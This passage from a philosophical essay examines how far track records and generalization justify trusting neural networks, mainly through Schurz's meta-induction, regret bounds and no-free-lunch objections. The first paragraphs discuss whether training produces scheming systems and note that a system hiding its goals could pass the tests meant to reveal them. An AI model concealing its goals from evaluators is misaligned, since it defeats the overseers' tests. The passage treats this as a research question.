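The comparison with overfitting is also limited, because a function that has merely memorized its training data does badly on a held-out test, whereas a scheming system would do well. Generalization is therefore strong evidence against treating all functions as equally probable, but much weaker evidence about which function training will produce when several would pass the test. The networks trained to form questions all generalized perfectly to new ambiguous sentences, but some learned the wrong rule.

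Anyone who infers that scheming is likely needs a measure of how often actual training produces each function, and an argument that, among the functions that fit the training data, it produces schemers a large share of the time. Belrose and Pope need less if they claim only that a bare count of functions is no evidence, and their objection supports that claim well. To conclude that scheming is unlikely, they would need the same measure and an argument that training produces the intended behavior most of the time.

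Researchers could estimate this measure for the two grammar rules by training 50 or 80 small networks and testing each on sentences that distinguish the rules. Doing the same with the largest models would be very expensive, and a system hiding its goals might also pass the tests meant to reveal them.

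## Choosing models by their track record

A held-out test supports trusting a network only on data from the same source as the test data, and often nobody can defend the assumption that the source will stay the same. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, argue that people can then justify calling a model the best choice given the available track records, but not calling it reliable.

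Some training methods, such as the invariant risk minimization that Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, try to cope with change. Invariant risk minimization uses data from several environments and keeps only the features that have the same relation to the labels in all of them. If one company sent most of the spam one year but not the next, a filter trained this way should ignore that company's address. But anyone who relies on the remaining features assumes that their relation to spam will hold in new mail. Spelda and Stritecky therefore turn to Schurz's meta-induction, which makes no assumption about where the data come from.

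### How the weighting works

Meta-induction combines the forecasts of several predictors, which can be trained networks, simple rules or people. Each predictor starts with a weight of 1, and every round has four steps:

1. Each predictor forecasts the next outcome, for example by giving a probability that a message is spam.
2. The method forecasts the weighted average of these forecasts.
3. The outcome becomes known, and each predictor receives a loss between 0 and 1. This could be the distance between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for spam and 0 for genuine mail.
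4. The method multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.

Suppose there are two filters, A and B, and η is ln 4, or about 1.39. A loss of 1 then divides a filter's weight by four, and a loss of 0.5 halves it.

| Round | Weights (A, B) | Forecasts (A, B) | Combined forecast | Outcome | Losses (A, B) | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
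| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.50 |

In round 2, for example, the combined forecast is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5, or 0.33. After three rounds, A's total loss is 0.5, B's is 1.5 and the combination's is 1.08. The combination's regret, its excess loss over the best predictor, is 0.58. A's weight is now 0.5 and B's is 0.125, so A's forecast will get 80 percent of the total weight in round 4.

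Copying whichever predictor has the best record so far can be less accurate than sticking with any one of them. Suppose someone does this with two filters, choosing A when they are tied, and the messages alternately fool only A and only B, starting with A. The copied filter is then wrong every time. After 10,000 messages, each filter has made 5,000 mistakes and the person copying the leader has made 10,000.

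### The regret bound

A weighted average avoids this problem if the loss is convex, which means that the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the forecasts' losses. With N predictors and T rounds, the standard bound for a suitable learning rate is

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

The proof follows the sum of the weights, which starts at N. In each round, the weighted average of the factors e^(−η × loss) is at most e^(−η × average loss + η²/8), by the inequality that also gave the margin for held-out tests. Convexity ensures that the combination loses no more than the weighted average loss. If L is the combination's total loss, the sum of the weights after T rounds is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). The sum is also at least as large as the best predictor's own weight, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that predictor's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

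L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η is √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound.

With 10 predictors and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 a round. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one an adversary chooses. If the number of rounds is unknown in advance, the learning rate can shrink over time. Spelda and Stritecky give a bound of 1.78√(ln N / T) a round for that version, or 0.027 in this example.

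The number of wrong yes-or-no answers is not a convex loss, so the method can instead follow one predictor chosen at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The bound then limits the expected number of extra mistakes, as long as the correct answer doesn't depend on the random choice.

### The best available predictor may be poor

The bound shows that meta-induction is nearly optimal among the available methods, which makes it a good means to an epistemic end, but it does not imply that any of those methods is accurate. If the best of ten filters has an average loss of 0.4 over the 10,000 rounds, the combination loses at most 0.411 a round on average. If every filter does no better than guessing, the combination may do no better either.

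Schurz uses the bound to answer Hume. Hans Reichenbach had argued that induction will succeed if any method does, but a clairvoyant might predict well in a world where induction fails. Schurz avoids this problem by applying induction to the methods themselves. If the clairvoyant's forecasts are available and turn out to be accurate, meta-induction will give them more weight.

He then argues from meta-induction to ordinary induction. The case for meta-induction is mathematical, so it doesn't assume that the future will resemble the past. Inductive methods have so far predicted better than alternatives such as clairvoyance, so meta-induction gives us reason to use them for the next prediction. This avoids the circularity in Salmon's example of the crystal gazer, because the argument doesn't rely on induction to justify induction.

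Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, disputes the move to ordinary induction. One reason for doubt is that the bound covers the combined forecast, not the predictor with the best record, and someone who copies the leader can be wrong every time. The combined forecast nearly matches the leader's only when one predictor is far ahead. With the learning rate set for 10 predictors and 10,000 rounds, a lead of 10 units of loss makes a predictor's weight only about 1.5 times its rival's, while a lead of 100 makes it about 73 times its rival's.

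Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, thinks Schurz's argument goes a long way toward justifying induction but needs the strong empirical premise that an inductive strategy has been significantly more successful than its rivals. He adds that the argument justifies following induction only for now. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, tries to extend the method from predicting the next case to justifying general claims. The difference matters for neural networks because a learned function is a rule for all inputs, not only the next one.

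### The no-free-lunch challenge

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, applies his no-free-lunch theorem to Schurz's proposal. Every way of combining predictors has the same expected loss when averaged evenly over all possible sequences of outcomes. This does not contradict the regret bound, which compares meta-induction with its own predictors on each sequence separately.

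For example, suppose one filter always forecasts 1 and the other always forecasts 0. Over 10,000 messages, always forecasting 0.5 loses exactly 5,000, whatever the messages are. At least one of the filters loses 5,000 or less, so meta-induction never loses more than about 5,059. If every message is spam, it loses only about 30. Its average loss over all sequences is still exactly 5,000, because its small extra losses on irregular sequences cancel its gains on regular ones.

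Wolpert accepts that methods can differ in such "head-to-head" comparisons. But he argues that conventional Bayesian decision theory, which compares expected losses, does not treat this as a reason to prefer one method. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that the averages are equal only if all sequences are equally probable. Under that assumption, over infinitely many rounds, the infinitely many worlds where meta-induction outperforms inferior methods have a total probability of zero. For shorter sequences, he cites simulations he ran with Paul Thorn, in which meta-induction did well on regular sequences and avoided large losses on irregular ones, but incurred a small regret.

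Wolpert denies that his argument depends on a uniform prior, since another version of the theorem averages evenly over all possible priors. Schurz answers that this average amounts to a uniform prior at a higher level. That seems correct, but his illustration is misleading. He treats every chance of a 1, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and calculates that the next event will be a 1 with probability 1/2. But if the chance stays the same from one event to the next, this prior gives two 1s in a row a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/4, and after one 1, the probability of another is 2/3. This prior therefore favors induction, unlike the one in Wolpert's theorem.

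Wolpert also rejects the claim that meta-induction must succeed if any method does. He proves that for some priors, choosing the learning method with the worst cross-validation score gives better predictions than chance, while choosing the one with the best score gives worse predictions than chance. Schurz agrees, but points out that his guarantee covers only accessible methods, meaning those whose forecasts meta-induction can use. If choosing the worst scorer works well, people can add that rule to the pool of methods, and meta-induction will approach the rule's success.

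The bound holds for whatever sequence occurs, so Schurz does not need to refute the theorem. But he needs people to value protection against regret, and someone who considered all sequences equally probable would have no reason to give up anything for it.

Wolpert's practical objection is harder to answer. He thinks the guarantees are weak for real science because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and do not revise their choice after every observation. The bound is tighter with fewer theories but looser with fewer tests. With three theories and 20 tests, the permitted regret is about 0.17 per test.

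### A pool that keeps growing

The bound assumes a fixed list of predictors, but people keep inventing new ones. A separate paper with the same main title, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (Sterkenburg 2019), argues that Schurz therefore needs a notion of optimality that applies to a growing pool of predictors.

One partial solution is to treat a newcomer as if it had always been in the pool and had agreed with the combined forecast until it arrived. From then on, the bound limits how much more the combination can lose than the newcomer. If 1,000 networks join at various times during 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 186. This is useful for a network that arrives early, but for one that arrives with 500 rounds left, it allows an average excess of 0.37 a round. If better networks keep arriving, the combination may never catch up with the latest one.

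### Waiting for the answers

Meta-induction also requires the correct answer after each forecast and the forecast that every predictor would have made. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that late answers increase regret in the short run. Suppose each message's correct label arrives only just before the hundredth message after it. One solution is to rotate through 100 copies of the method, so that each copy receives the label for its last message before it forecasts again. Each copy handles 100 of the 10,000 messages and, with ten predictors, has a regret of at most 10.7. The total regret is therefore at most 1,073, or about 0.11 per message, which is ten times the limit without delay.

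Sometimes researchers can never check whether a model's prediction was correct. Spelda and Stritecky's examples include networks that reconstruct images of distant astronomical objects from sparse telescope data, where nobody can compare the result with the object itself. Researchers then have to rely on synthetic data or on data from their own surroundings. Spelda and Stritecky say that this doesn't affect the optimality of meta-induction. That is true of the theorem, but the track record then measures success on the substitute data, and researchers need a separate argument that the networks also succeed on the distant objects.

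Spelda and Stritecky also recommend public leaderboards as records of success. But a typical leaderboard gives each network one score on a fixed test, so it does not show how well the networks handled a series of new outcomes. Someone who picks the top entry is copying the leader, a strategy the bound does not cover. They recognize that records of success in actual use are scarce.

### When the best predictor changes

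Spelda and Stritecky say meta-induction can "adapt to arbitrary distribution shifts". This overstates the guarantee, because the bound compares the combination with the best single predictor over the whole period. Suppose filter A is always right about the first 5,000 messages and always wrong about the next 5,000, while filter B does the opposite. By the halfway point A has almost all the weight, and B needs nearly the entire second half to catch up. The combination is therefore wrong about almost every message in the second half, but its regret is close to zero because its total loss is about 5,000, the same as each filter's.

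Adding rules that switch between filters solves this particular problem. If the pool contains all 20,000 rules that start with either filter and switch at most once during the 10,000 messages, the regret is at most about 223. One of these rules switches at exactly the right moment and makes no mistakes, so the combination's total loss is also at most about 223. The guarantee still requires no assumption about the messages, but people have to decide which switching rules to include in the pool, and knowing how spammers behave can help.

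Even with a well-chosen pool, the bound limits only the total loss. When one filter has nearly all the weight, the combination will be wrong whenever that filter is wrong, and the bound does not make this unlikely for the next message. Like Neyman's policy for acting on test results, meta-induction is justified as a policy, but that justification does not extend to each forecast.

### Choosing among networks and regularizers

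Meta-induction can compare regularization principles as well as trained networks, as Spelda and Stritecky suggest for simplicity and compression. A company with a long series of tasks could train a network with each of five regularizers for every task, measure their error rates once the answers are known, and update the regularizers' weights. If it uses a network picked at random in proportion to these weights, its expected error rate, averaged over the tasks, exceeds that of the best single regularizer by at most 9 percentage points over 100 tasks and 2.8 points over 1,000. This gives the company a reason to prefer a regularizer with a much better record, without any claim that simple functions are more likely to be true. But the guarantee is too loose to settle small differences, such as the 0.28 points that weight decay added to Inception's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

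The record also cannot distinguish between networks that have always given the same answers. If two networks follow different grammar rules, the method keeps weighting them equally until a question comes up on which the rules give different answers. It has to answer that question before there is any evidence of which network was right.

For a single network, N is 1 and ln N is 0, so the bound guarantees only that the network will do as well as itself, which is also true of a network trained on random labels.
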